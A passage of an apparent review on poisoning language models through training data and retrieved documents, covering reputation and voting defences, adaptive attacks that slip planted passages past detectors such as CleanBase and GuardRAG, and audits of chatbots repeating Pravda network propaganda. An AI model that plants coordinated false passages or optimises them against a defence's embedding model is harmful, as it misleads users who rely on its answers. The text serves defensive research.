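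If a developer rejected every page that accepts comments without an account, attackers who plant comments in training data might need only a little more effort. By Graf and colleagues' estimates, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to search roughly 250,000 pages instead of 190,000, and would need accounts. Nobody has measured what those accounts would cost, but one account may work on many sites that share a comment service.

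Reputation could do more to protect search results, where a single false page may otherwise be enough to mislead a model. In the ReliableRAG experiments, a false document had little effect when the reputation scores were perfect. With scores that accurate, an attacker would need to get the claim onto a highly rated site that also ranks well for the question, which is much harder than setting up a new page. Less accurate scores would give less protection.

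Reputation can help the attacker if the system trusts the authorship stated in a document. The invented signs of authority in the experiments by Chang and colleagues worked this way. A system should therefore identify the publisher from the address it fetched and a rating that the attacker can't edit. The argument about cost holds only for reputation established this way.

### The effect on truthful but little-known sources

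The Beagle, a local news site, reprinted the police announcement about the bushfires in full, while much larger outlets spread the misleading version. A ranking by popularity would have put the better source lower. The Learn2Discern results suggest that asking a language model to weigh outlets could have a similar effect, since popularity influenced the models slightly more than reliability did.

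Knowledge-based trust was partly an attempt to avoid this, since it doesn't penalise a site for having few facts if they are correct. But the extraction programs found only one fact on each of more than a billion pages, too little to judge a page by. Dong and colleagues combine such pages with others from the same site, but that doesn't help a site with only a few pages.

Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context. Companies can lobby or capture institutions, and members of marginalised groups may know more about their own situation than an official body does. Expertise also matters. Models generally rank newspapers above individuals, but the researchers cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Zhong and colleagues' approach might be fairer to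 small sources, because it considers whether a source has expertise or first-hand access to the information in question.

If new sites start with a neutral rating, an attacker whose site gets a bad rating can register another domain and start over. Starting them with a low rating makes this less effective, but it also puts honest new sites at a disadvantage, along with sites in languages that the raters don't cover.

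One compromise is to use reputation to decide which documents to check instead of which to delete. In the earlier example of a billion documents, 1,000 of them poisoned, suppose the least reputable tenth contained 900 of the poisoned ones. A grounding check with the same error rates, run only on that tenth, would catch 828 poisoned documents and raise about a million false alarms. About one flag in 1,200 would be correct, compared with one in 11,000 for the whole corpus, and the check would need a tenth of the computation. Deleting everything flagged would remove about 1% of the unpoisoned documents from little-known sites, whereas deleting the whole tenth would remove them all.

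## Tests of consistency across documents

A system without a trusted reference or reliable ratings can still compare documents with one another. If four articles agree on a figure and a fifth gives a different one, the fifth is probably wrong. This method works on any subject, but it can fail badly when the same person wrote several of the documents.

### The argument for voting

Trusting the majority makes sense if two things are true: each source is right more often than not, and the sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose that five sources each have a 70% chance of correctly answering a yes-or-no question. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

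10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

With 11 such sources, the majority would be right about 92% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published this argument about juries in 1785.

If five independent sources were each right only 30% of the time, the majority would be right 16% of the time, and adding more sources would lower its accuracy further. If all five had copied one article that was right 70% of the time, the majority would also be right 70% of the time.

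Planted passages violate both assumptions because they are always wrong and all give the same wrong answer. The table shows the effect of replacing some of the five sources with planted passages.

| Planted passages among five | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 34% |
| 3 | 0% |

Questions with many possible answers are a little easier to defend, because honest mistakes tend to differ. Two correct sources could outvote three that each contain a different mistake, but not three planted passages that make the same false claim.

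### Weighing sources and detecting copies

Truth discovery improves on simple voting by giving more weight to more accurate sources. Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu described an early method, TruthFinder, in 2007. It starts by giving every website the same trust score and calculates a confidence score for each claim from the trust scores of the sites that make it. It then resets each site's trust score to the average confidence score of that site's claims, and repeats both steps until the scores stabilize. Knowledge-based trust, described in the previous section, also estimates the accuracy of sites and claims together.

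For a yes-or-no question, a suitable weight for an independent source with accuracy A is

ln(A / (1 − A))

A source that is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. The better source therefore outweighs three of the weaker ones, but not four.

The same loop can also reinforce a falsehood. Suppose three planted sources contradict two honest ones, all five start with an estimated accuracy of 70%, and the system knows nothing else about them. The first round gives the false claim a probability of 70%, which lowers the estimated accuracy of the honest sources to 30%. In the second round, the probability of the false claim rises to 98.6%. Evidence about the sources' other claims could prevent this, unless the attacker has copied accurate facts onto the planted sites.

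Copy detection tests the assumption that sources are independent. Its main idea, which Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava set out in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), is that two sources that share a mistake are much more likely to be copying than two that share a correct answer. Suppose that two sites are each right 90% of the time and otherwise pick at random from ten wrong answers. The table compares independent sites with a pair in which one copies the other's answer 80% of the time.

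| | Independent | One copies the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the right answer | 81% | 88.2% | 1.1 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 0.1% | 8.0% | 80 |

A shared error multiplies the odds of copying by 80, while a shared correct answer hardly changes them. Once copying looks likely, the system can give the copied answer less weight.

This is difficult because the system must first work out which shared answers are wrong. If the vote has already picked the planted claim as true, the sites that repeat it appear to agree on a correct answer, which is poor evidence of copying. A shared number can also be a coincidence. In the bushfire case, the police and The Australian both arrived at 183 while counting different things.

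### How RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG work

RobustRAG, which Chong Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, defends retrieval systems by applying voting to the passages behind an answer. An ordinary system puts all the retrieved passages in one prompt, where a planted passage can affect how the model uses the others. RobustRAG instead gives the model one passage at a time, collects a separate answer for each, and combines the answers. For short answers, it can choose the most common one. For longer answers, it extracts keywords, keeps those that enough of the answers share, and has the model write a final answer from them.

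The guarantee holds however persuasive the planted text is. For a vote on short answers, let *a* be the number of honest passages that lead the model to the right answer, *b* the number that lead it to the most common wrong answer, and *m* the number of planted passages. The right answer is certain to win if

a > b + m

because the worst the planted passages can do is add *m* votes to the strongest wrong answer. The keyword version needs the honest passages alone to bring the right keywords up to the threshold. To keep a false keyword out, the planted passages and any honest ones that produce it must together stay below the threshold.

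ReliabilityRAG, which Zeyu Shen and colleagues proposed in 2025, also starts by generating a separate answer from each passage. It then uses a natural language inference model to identify contradictory answers, and looks for the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. The language model answers from that set. If two sets are the same size, the system chooses the one with higher-ranked passages.

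This rule always excludes every planted passage if the largest consistent set of honest passages is bigger than any consistent set that includes a planted one. When all the honest passages agree and every planted passage contradicts them, the honest passages only need to outnumber the planted ones. But if the inference model fails to detect a contradiction, the rule can keep a planted passage along with the honest majority. This could easily happen with the bushfire claim, since a model might not detect the conflict between "legal action against 183 people" and "183 arrests for arson".

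### When the vote fails

Li and colleagues tested both defences in the experiment described earlier, with three planted passages per question and five passages given to the reader. When at least one planted passage reached the reader, the undefended system gave the false answer 57.6% of the time. With either defence, it still did so 51.2% of the time. The defences also lowered accuracy on clean passages from 32.8% to 21.6%.

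The two defences scored the same because the test used short answers and counted any two different answers as contradictory. The largest consistent set was then the group of passages that supported the most common answer, so the result doesn't show how well ReliabilityRAG would work on longer answers.

The defended systems gave the false answer 22.8% of the time with one planted passage among the five, 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three. The vote often failed with two, even though planted passages were a minority, because many honest passages didn't contain the answer. If only one honest passage leads to the right answer, *a* is 1, and two planted passages are enough to win the vote. Li and colleagues don't dispute the guarantees, which apply only when their conditions are met.

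Voting works better when planted passages are rarer. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) planted one passage among ten, and RobustRAG reduced the attack's success against Mistral-7B from 40% to 11% on Natural Questions and from 34% to 3% on MS MARCO. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested larger numbers of planted passages. The table gives average attack success rates on the same two question sets and HotpotQA, including results for their own defence, GuardRAG.

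| Defence | Llama-2-13B, 3 of 10 planted | Llama-2-13B, 5 of 10 | GPT-4o, 3 of 10 | GPT-4o, 5 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 81% | 25% | 31% |
| RobustRAG | 28% | 70% | 27% | 33% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 15% | 40% | 17% | 41% |
| GuardRAG | 6% | 5% | 6% | 3% |

Both voting methods helped the older, weaker Llama model, especially with three planted passages. RobustRAG gave GPT-4o no protection, and with five planted passages ReliabilityRAG made it more likely to give the false answer. GPT-4o could often resist false passages when it read all the passages together, and answering from one passage at a time may have removed that advantage.

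Comparing answers from several models doesn't make the evidence behind them independent. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that screens documents as they enter the collection, ranks retrieved documents by trust, and compares answers from three companies' models. It reduced the success rate of the original PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%. But when the researchers adapted the planted documents to get past the initial screening, the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% on an undefended system.

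Mohanty and colleagues had expected the later layers to work as long as planted passages made up less than half of what was retrieved. The limits they measured in three collections were 21%, 25% and 56%. Once poisoned passages dominated, agreement among the three models became misleading. It reached 0.96 out of 1 while the attack succeeded about 99% of the time, because all three models were reading the same poisoned passages. The researchers conclude that independence comes from reading passages separately, as in RobustRAG, and not from using models made by different companies.

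Checking individual claims has the same weakness. The defence that Yu and colleagues tested extracts claims from the documents and scores each one as

risk = influence × (1 − support)

Influence measures how much the answer changes when the claim is removed, and support is the share of related claims from other documents that agree with it. The system rejects claims with a risk above 0.65. A claim with an influence of 0.9 and no support would have a risk of 0.9 and be rejected, but if half of the related claims agreed with it, its risk would be 0.45 and it would pass. Planted documents that supported each other got past this check 70.3% of the time. Yu and colleagues conclude that once an attacker controls several sources, the system needs evidence from outside the collection, such as a verified knowledge base or information about who published each document.

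### Looking for passages that agree too closely

Planted passages on the same question tend to resemble each other, so a defence can treat very close agreement as suspicious. CoordGuard, the method that Li and colleagues propose, uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each pair of passages it calculates

W = S × min(s₁, s₂)

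where S is the similarity between the two passages, and s₁ and s₂ are their similarities to the question. Taking the smaller of these means that both passages must be relevant for the pair to score highly. CoordGuard links pairs that score unusually high for that question, finds groups of linked passages, and ranks the groups by closeness, relevance and size. It can then remove the top group before the model answers. At no point does it assess whether a claim is true.

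When CoordGuard always removed the top group, attack success fell from 57.6% to 16.7%. Removing the same number of passages at random was much less effective, so the choice of passages mattered. But accuracy on clean passages fell from 32.8% to 19.2%. The model scored 15.5% with no passages, so the filter removed most of the benefit of retrieval.

In this mode, CoordGuard removed passages for 92% of attacked questions and 90% of clean ones, so it was nearly useless as an alarm. A gentler version, which acts only when the top group's score is unusually high compared with scores for clean questions, is a more practical compromise. It allowed 33.1% of attacks to succeed but kept accuracy on clean passages at 31.5%. With another setting, it acted on 51% of attacked questions and 10% of clean ones. If one question in 1,000 were attacked, only about one in 200 of its interventions would be on an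 attacked question.

Blocking the attacker's answer doesn't necessarily produce the right one. Where the attack had originally succeeded, the strict version of CoordGuard led to the right answer 21.0% of the time and to some other wrong answer 60.8% of the time. Replacing the removed passages with lower-ranked search results raised the share of right answers to 40.2%. In that test, however, the researchers had made sure the lower-ranked results contained no planted passages.

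GuardRAG retrieves ten passages instead of five, deletes near-identical copies, and clusters the rest. It then uses the same three criteria as CoordGuard to pick the most suspicious cluster of at least three passages, and removes it. In 862 of 900 test cases, all the retrieved planted passages fell into a single cluster, which explains the low attack success rates in the table above.

Quan and colleagues' defence, RAGSentinel, does the opposite and removes passages that differ from the rest. A separate language model reads the question alone and then with each passage, and the system records how each passage changes that model's internal activity. It subtracts the average change, finds a central point that a few extreme passages can't move far, and discards passages far from that point. The answering model then uses at most half of the retrieved passages.

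The researchers prove that this removes every planted passage if fewer than half of the passages are planted, the honest ones have similar effects on the model's activity, and the planted ones have effects that are different enough from those. They don't claim that every false document meets the last condition, and an article with one altered number might not.

When one of ten passages was planted, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 3–11% of the time against RAGSentinel and 32–61% of the time without a defence. When two were planted, it still succeeded less than 14% of the time against RAGSentinel. When four were planted, still a minority, the system gave the false answer more often than the right one.

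RAGSentinel works best against one or two planted passages among many genuine ones, whereas CoordGuard works best against a group, so a developer has to choose a defence without knowing how many passages the attacker has planted. When Li and colleagues varied only the number of planted passages, 21.3% of attacks succeeded against CoordGuard with one and 6.7% with two. They also tested SeCon-RAG, an earlier defence that divides the passages into two clusters and keeps the more consistent one. Attacks succeeded against it 40.7% of the time, because the more consistent cluster was often the planted one.

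### Why true reports also cluster

Independent reports of the same event usually resemble each other because they describe the same facts. The day after the New South Wales police announcement, a search for bushfire arrests might have returned five accurate articles with the same figures and similar wording. CoordGuard could have picked those articles as the most suspicious group and left a misleading post in place.

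The test results suggest that this problem is common. In 80% of the cases where CoordGuard lowered accuracy on clean Natural Questions passages, it had removed every passage that supported the answer. Near-identical copies accounted for only 1% of these cases, so deleting duplicates wouldn't have helped much.

Jiao and colleagues tested this problem directly by adding extra versions of correct passages to clean search results. GuardRAG's accuracy stayed at 90% when the additions were near-identical copies, because it deletes those first. When the additions were paraphrases, accuracy fell to 72%, and GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the honest passages. News agency stories that many newspapers rewrite could cause the same problem.

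Copy detection has an advantage over similarity scores here because it looks for shared mistakes. Similarity scores are much the same for five accurate reports as for five copies of a false one.

### Scanning a whole collection

*CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for suspicious groups of documents before anyone asks a question. It links each document to its ten nearest neighbours by similarity of meaning, keeps only links whose similarity is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and flags any group of three or more documents that are all linked to one another.

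The researchers mainly describe CleanBase as a defence against prompt injection, but they also tested it against the PoisonedRAG attack in six document collections. It missed an average of 5.7% of the documents planted by the basic version of the attack and flagged 1.9% of clean ones. DataSentinel, which is designed to detect hidden instructions, missed 98.4% of the same planted documents.

Even a false alarm rate below 2% means many wrongly flagged documents. The Natural Questions collection had 2.68 million clean documents and 500 planted ones. CleanBase caught about 450 of the planted documents but also flagged about 48,000 clean ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 was correct.

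Removing all the flagged documents still worked fairly well. Attack success on Natural Questions fell from 88% to 12%. The quality of answers to ordinary questions hardly changed, because other documents contained much of the same information. Jin and colleagues also wrote questions about documents that CleanBase or the other detectors had wrongly flagged. After CleanBase's deletions, the system found the right document for 85.0% of these questions, down from 93.8%. This loss would matter more in a collection where each fact appears only once.

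### Attackers who vary their wording

Simple rewording doesn't defeat these methods, because embedding models are designed to give similar scores to texts with similar meanings. CoordGuard detected paraphrased planted passages more easily than the originals. Li and colleagues also tried passages that supported the same false answer with different arguments. These succeeded 67.8% of the time instead of 55.8% against an undefended system, but only 14.4% of the time against CoordGuard. CoordGuard also found groups when every planted passage gave a different wrong answer, which suggests that it detects passages written for the same question more than agreement on a claim.

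Attackers do better when they deliberately vary their passages. The table shows results from several such tests, each with its own questions and models.

| Defence | Attack | Success without the defence | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoordGuard | Less coordinated passages | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| GuardRAG | Passages in two separate groups | 76% | 6% |
| GuardRAG | Passages chosen using feedback from the defence | 77% | 23% |
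| CleanBase | Passages reworded to differ | 46.8% | 20.0% |
| CleanBase | Passages optimised with full knowledge of the defence | 38.7% | 37.3% |

In the last case, CleanBase missed 96.1% of the planted documents. The attacker had access to the defence's embedding model, so keeping that model secret might help.

CleanBase also can't detect one or two planted documents on a question, since it flags only groups of three or more. Jin and colleagues argue that attackers who plant so few documents succeed less often. With no defence in place, planting two documents instead of five lowered the success rate on a set of financial questions from 42% to 29%. But the drop can be much smaller, as the single-document attacks described earlier show.

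The tests may also make groups of planted passages seem easier to find than they would be in practice. In the main experiments by Li and colleagues, a language model wrote all three passages for a question in a single response. Passages by different people, or written months apart, might be less alike.

### What 91% accuracy can mean

Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, combine a consistency check with other signals. Their detector calculates a trust score

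T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

where F measures whether the retrieved documents support the answer, C measures whether the documents agree with each other, and P is the estimated probability of poisoning. It reduces the score further when P is very high, and flags answers that score below 0.5.

The main test, on TruthfulQA, had 100 cases, 15 of them poisoned. The detector caught 6 of the 15, a sensitivity of 40%, and raised no false alarms. Its accuracy was 91%, but a program that labelled every case clean would have been 85% accurate. The table shows separate tests of each type of poisoning, again with 15 poisoned cases in 100.

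| Change to the document | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Added an instruction | 99% | 100% |
| Added a contradicting statement | 92% | 53% |
| Added misleading qualifiers | 88% | 20% |
| Replaced a name or number | 85% | 0% |

Replacing a name or number comes closest to a semantically clean falsehood, and the detector caught none of these changes. Its 85% accuracy came entirely from correctly classifying cases that weren't poisoned. Giri and colleagues point out that the sensitivity figures may be slightly too low, because a case counted as poisoned even if the system hadn't retrieved the altered document.

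In two other settings, the detector was less accurate than the same baseline of labelling everything clean. Its accuracy was 73% on FEVER and 71% when a Qwen model wrote the answers to TruthfulQA questions. The baseline also rises as poison gets rarer. If one document in 1,000 were poisoned, labelling everything clean would be 99.9% accurate.

### Could this work on pretraining data?

None of the defences in this section was tested on a pretraining corpus. CleanBase comes closest because it scans an entire collection, but the largest collection it was tested on had only 5.4 million documents. At its average false alarm rate of 1.9%, it would flag about 19 million clean documents in a corpus of a billion. Many of those would probably be accurate reports of the same events.

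Most of the other methods also need a question to select a few passages to compare. A pretraining corpus comes with no questions, so the developer would first have to extract claims from every document and match those about the same fact. Knowledge-based trust did this for simple facts on millions of websites, but extraction errors were common.

A consistency check also needs documents that contradict the planted claim. A well-known subject may have thousands of them, and a vote would probably favour the truth. But if the subject is obscure, three planted documents might be the only ones that cover it, and they would agree perfectly. Truth discovery would count that agreement as support, and copy detection would lack a competing answer to indicate that the shared claim was a mistake.

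A developer could treat claims without independent confirmation as risky and check them first, though many true claims also come from a single source. The accurate reports about the bushfires all repeated one police announcement, so a good detector of copied text would count them as one source. It might also count the many posts about 183 arsonists as one source. The developer would then have one source for each claim, and could choose between them only by checking the announcement itself or deciding which source to trust.

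## Audits of deployed chatbots and search assistants

In the experiments described so far, researchers controlled the false text that a model received. People who audit a public chatbot see only its answers and sometimes links to its sources. When the chatbot repeats a falsehood, it may have learned the claim in training or retrieved it from the web while answering. It may also have repeated a false assumption from the question that appeared in neither its training data nor its search results.

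The age of the claim helps separate these explanations. Developers collect most training text months before they release a model, so a chatbot that repeats a story from last week almost certainly didn't learn it in training. A link to a page containing the claim suggests that the chatbot retrieved it. If the claim is old and the answer has no links, an outsider usually can't tell which explanation is right.

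### NewsGuard's audit of the Pravda network

The best-known audits concern the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites (as of early 2025) that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) cites an estimate of 3.6 million articles a year, yet one of the main English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that the network probably exists to influence AI models, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming". The volume of articles and the lack of readers make this a reasonable inference, but they don't prove what the operators intended.

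NewsGuard chose 15 of the 207 false claims it had found on the network and tested ten chatbots on each claim with three prompts: a neutral question, a prompt worded as if the claim were true, and a prompt meant to elicit misinformation, which NewsGuard calls "malign". The chatbots repeated the false claim in 151 of the 450 answers (about 34%), debunked it in 217 and did neither in 82.

Some of these failures clearly came from retrieval. Asked whether Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, only weeks before NewsGuard published its results. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles that made false claims, so at least 95 of the 151 false answers had no such link. Those answers could have come from other websites, from training or from the wording of the question. NewsGuard also suggests that the network is saturating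 training data, but the audit didn't test this.

The malign prompts make the headline figure hard to interpret, because a chatbot that writes propaganda on request may only be following instructions. These prompts produced 150 of the 450 answers, so they could account for nearly all 151 failures. NewsGuard didn't publish the totals for each type of prompt, but its examples show that ordinary questions also caused failures. For example, six of the ten chatbots accepted the false premise of "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?"

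### Gaps in reliable coverage

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Misinformation Review. On 22 April 2025 they gave 13 English prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. They ran each prompt on each chatbot four times from Manchester and four from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

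The researchers attribute these links mainly to data voids, which are subjects with little reliable coverage. The type of prompt made a large difference:

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from the NewsGuard audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Very specific claims from Pravda articles | 5 | 160 | 20 |

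Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all types of prompt. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation among those that repeated it.

The complaint about the prompts is fair, although only a third of NewsGuard's were malign. The complaint about scoring seems overstated. NewsGuard's published rules count an answer as a debunk if it identifies the claim as misinformation, and as a failure if it repeats the claim with only a warning to be careful. The Harvard study scored such answers more leniently. Roughly ten of its answers with Pravda links presented the claim as one side of "conflicting reports". Counting them all as failures would raise the study's rate from 5% to about 7%, so the difference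 in scoring explains little of the gap between 5% and 34%.

The choice of chatbots and prompts probably explains more. NewsGuard included six chatbots that the Harvard study left out, and the Harvard study had no separate category of malign prompts. Developers may also have reacted to NewsGuard's publicity before the Harvard study, which reused five of NewsGuard's prompts.

NewsGuard had addressed data voids before the Harvard study appeared. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025) accepts that chatbots handle well-covered events much better than obscure ones, but argues that propagandists deliberately exploit the gaps in coverage. In January 2025, for example, Russian state media invented a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen and reported that he had died in a Russian strike on Ukraine. Almost nothing else online mentioned anyone of that name, and several chatbots repeated the story.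 Sadeghi edits NewsGuard's work on AI and foreign influence. The article promotes a NewsGuard product that supplies AI companies with debunked claims, so the company has a commercial interest in the problem.

Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit gaps would concentrate on neglected subjects, whereas Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered it. They acknowledge that they can't rule out deliberate targeting.

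The two explanations are compatible, since a propaganda campaign can produce a false article that then reaches the model because of a gap in coverage. In the fact-checking experiments by Wu and colleagues, planted passages worked best on claims with little existing evidence, so we would expect deliberate planting to succeed on obscure subjects too. The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy. If the main problem is missing coverage, publishing accurate reports would do more good than blocking Pravda.

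Neither study explains most of its false answers. In the Harvard study, Gemini produced about 14 of the 21 false answers, but nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Retrieval from a data void may explain Copilot's links, but there is much less evidence about why Gemini was wrong. The researchers doubt that Gemini was making things up, because they found no invented web addresses and several chatbots failed on the same prompts.

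### The effect of language and wording

All the Harvard prompts were in English, which has more fact-checks and news coverage than most languages. Sadeghi reports that NewsGuard tested chatbots in seven languages in January 2025 and found that they did worse in Russian, Chinese and Spanish. Other testers found that chatbots often cited Pravda in Finnish, Gaelic and the Scandinavian languages.

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which asked four chatbots 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. About 18% of the 300 answers cited sources linked to the Russian state. The rate differed little between languages, from 9 of 60 answers in French and German to 12 of 60 in Spanish and Italian. All five languages are widely spoken, so the result doesn't contradict the findings on Finnish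 or Gaelic.

Answers cited Russian state-linked sources more often when the prompt was slanted, rising from 11% of the time for neutral questions to 18% for biased ones and 24% for prompts that demanded evidence for a fixed opinion. Only two links in the audit led to the Pravda network. The researchers counted sources rather than false claims, and a state-linked source can be accurate on a particular point. The links show that the material came from retrieval.

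A false or one-sided article can escape a reputation check when another site reposts it. ChatGPT cited an article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. A filter that blocked only RT's own domain would have missed it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Pravda links have also reached two more trusted places, Wikipedia's sources and the notes that users of the social network X write to correct misleading posts.

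### NewsGuard's later rounds

When NewsGuard repeated its Pravda audit in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing the network but still repeated its claims, citing other unreliable Russian sources instead. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's Copilot similarly stopped quoting Pravda directly in March 2025 and began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. However, the Harvard researchers still found Pravda links in Copilot's answers on 22 April, so either the change was incomplete or different users got different results. The links in both accounts suggest that the chatbots retrieved the claims when answering, and that blocking a list of domains gives limited protection while copies remain elsewhere.

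Other rounds covered false claims in the news more generally. In August 2025 chatbots repeated them 35% of the time, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. A year earlier, chatbots had declined to answer 31% of the prompts, but with web search they now answered all of them. Sadeghi explains that they now draw on live search results, including pages that propagandists have planted. That is plausible, but the audit compared different models and claims a year apart, so it can't isolate the effect of search.

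NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026, in a test of 11 chatbots and 10 claims. The claims covered a mix of topics, so this result isn't an update of the 34% for Pravda claims. Still, the three rates are similar. If chatbots repeat false claims from the news about as often as they repeat Pravda's, the Pravda result alone is weak evidence that the network's huge output made the chatbots worse.

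Results for individual chatbots are based on few answers. Euronews (2025) reports that the chatbot from Mistral, a French company, had the same failure rate of 37% in August 2024 and August 2025. The Decoder gives the figure as 36.67%, which corresponds to 11 failures in 30 answers. With only 30 answers, each one changes the score by more than three percentage points.

In April 2026, NewsGuard tested the free version of Anthropic's Claude on ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Iranian falsehoods. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that Claude repeated the Russian claims in 3 of 20 answers to neutral or leading questions, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. In seven earlier audits, it had cited such sources in 4% of answers to similar prompts. If the true rate had stayed at 4% and the answers were independent, three or more such answers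 in 20 would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is some evidence that Claude had got worse, but it is weaker than the calculation suggests because each claim was used in two of the 20 prompts and the claims were new.

One of Claude's errors closely resembles a semantically clean falsehood. The planted claim was that, according to Human Rights Watch, 450 Ukrainians die every month trying to cross the Tisza river into Hungary to avoid the draft. Claude confirmed it and linked to a Pravda page and a 2024 RT article. The RT article reported that 45 men had died crossing the river, which was accurate at the time. A grounding check against that article could have caught the error, but only if it compared both the number and the period it covered.

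### Chatbots, search pages and AI summaries

*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, August 2026) gives the main results of a test that the US broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard. NewsGuard's researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, when in fact Russia had shelled it. NPR put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

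| Type of result | Number checked | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 180 | 12 | 6.7% |
| First pages of search results | 120 | 18 | 15% |
| AI summaries in search results | 62 | No count given | Higher than for search pages |

Since the summaries failed more often than the search pages, at least 10 of the 62 must have failed. The combined rate doesn't show the large difference between companies. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and were wrong on most of those.

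The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. Nearly a fifth of their answers neither debunked the story nor counted as failures. The chatbots did better than the search engines, even though the scoring favoured the search engines by failing a results page only if all its relevant links offered false information. A page with one accurate article among several false ones would pass, though a hurried reader might click on a false one.

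These stories were too recent for most models to have learned them in training, so the failures probably came from retrieval or from accepting the premise of the question. The results from the search pages are evidence only about retrieval. The reason the summaries did worse than the chatbots is less clear, but a summary may only condense the top results, while a chatbot can search again or detect that a story conflicts with its training data.

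Abu-Fadel also reports two attribution errors. Meta AI credited the French magazine Le Point with a false story about Ukrainian soldiers that came from a video imitating the magazine. Claude had made the same mistake in NewsGuard's April test, citing a Pravda page instead of Le Point's own site. In a separate study of Google's AI summaries, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages didn't support about 11% of the factual claims. A link beside a false claim is therefore good but imperfect evidence of where the claim came from.

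Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the supposed failures included useful context and links. Rarity affects how often users will see such errors, but it doesn't rebut the result, because an attacker can choose a rare subject and then encourage people to search for it.

### Deliberate plants

The clearest evidence of a successful plant is a technology journalist's account, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Poisoning AI Training Data*. The journalist spent 20 minutes writing a false article for their own website about which tech journalists are best at eating hot dogs. The article ranked its author first, based on a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI summaries repeated the ranking, but Claude didn't.

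This was an effect of retrieval, despite the title of Schneier's post, because no developer could have collected the article, trained a model on it and released the model within a day. The case confirms outside the laboratory that a single document can be enough to mislead a chatbot when nothing else covers the subject. The chatbots sometimes said the article might be a joke. After the journalist added a line saying it wasn't satire, they seemed to take it more seriously for a while. Retrieval systems may therefore be more sensitive to such labels, including false ones, than the models Slocum and colleagues trained on documents with warning notices.

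Retrieval can also correct this kind of error quickly. On the day of Schneier's post, a reader commented that Grok's answer described the article as a deliberate fake and mentioned the press coverage. This is only one unverified answer, and most planted claims get no press coverage.

Organised campaigns can plant far more text. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes an Israeli-funded website that posed as an American think tank and published about 100 reports, totalling more than half a million words, in nine days. According to a researcher at the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, the Israeli government paid the advertising firm behind the site nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The aim was apparently to make chatbots argue for Israel's position.

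This case shows an attempt, but no effect on any chatbot was measured. The 100 reports would be a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus, but they could have more influence in search results, as one-sided documents did in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. Auditors would have to ask chatbots the same questions before and after the reports were published, and check which pages the chatbots retrieved.

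### Evidence of effects through training

The strongest field evidence about training concerns state media, which mixes true, misleading and false reports. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compared models' answers to political questions in different languages. The answers were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Other differences between the languages could contribute to this correlation.

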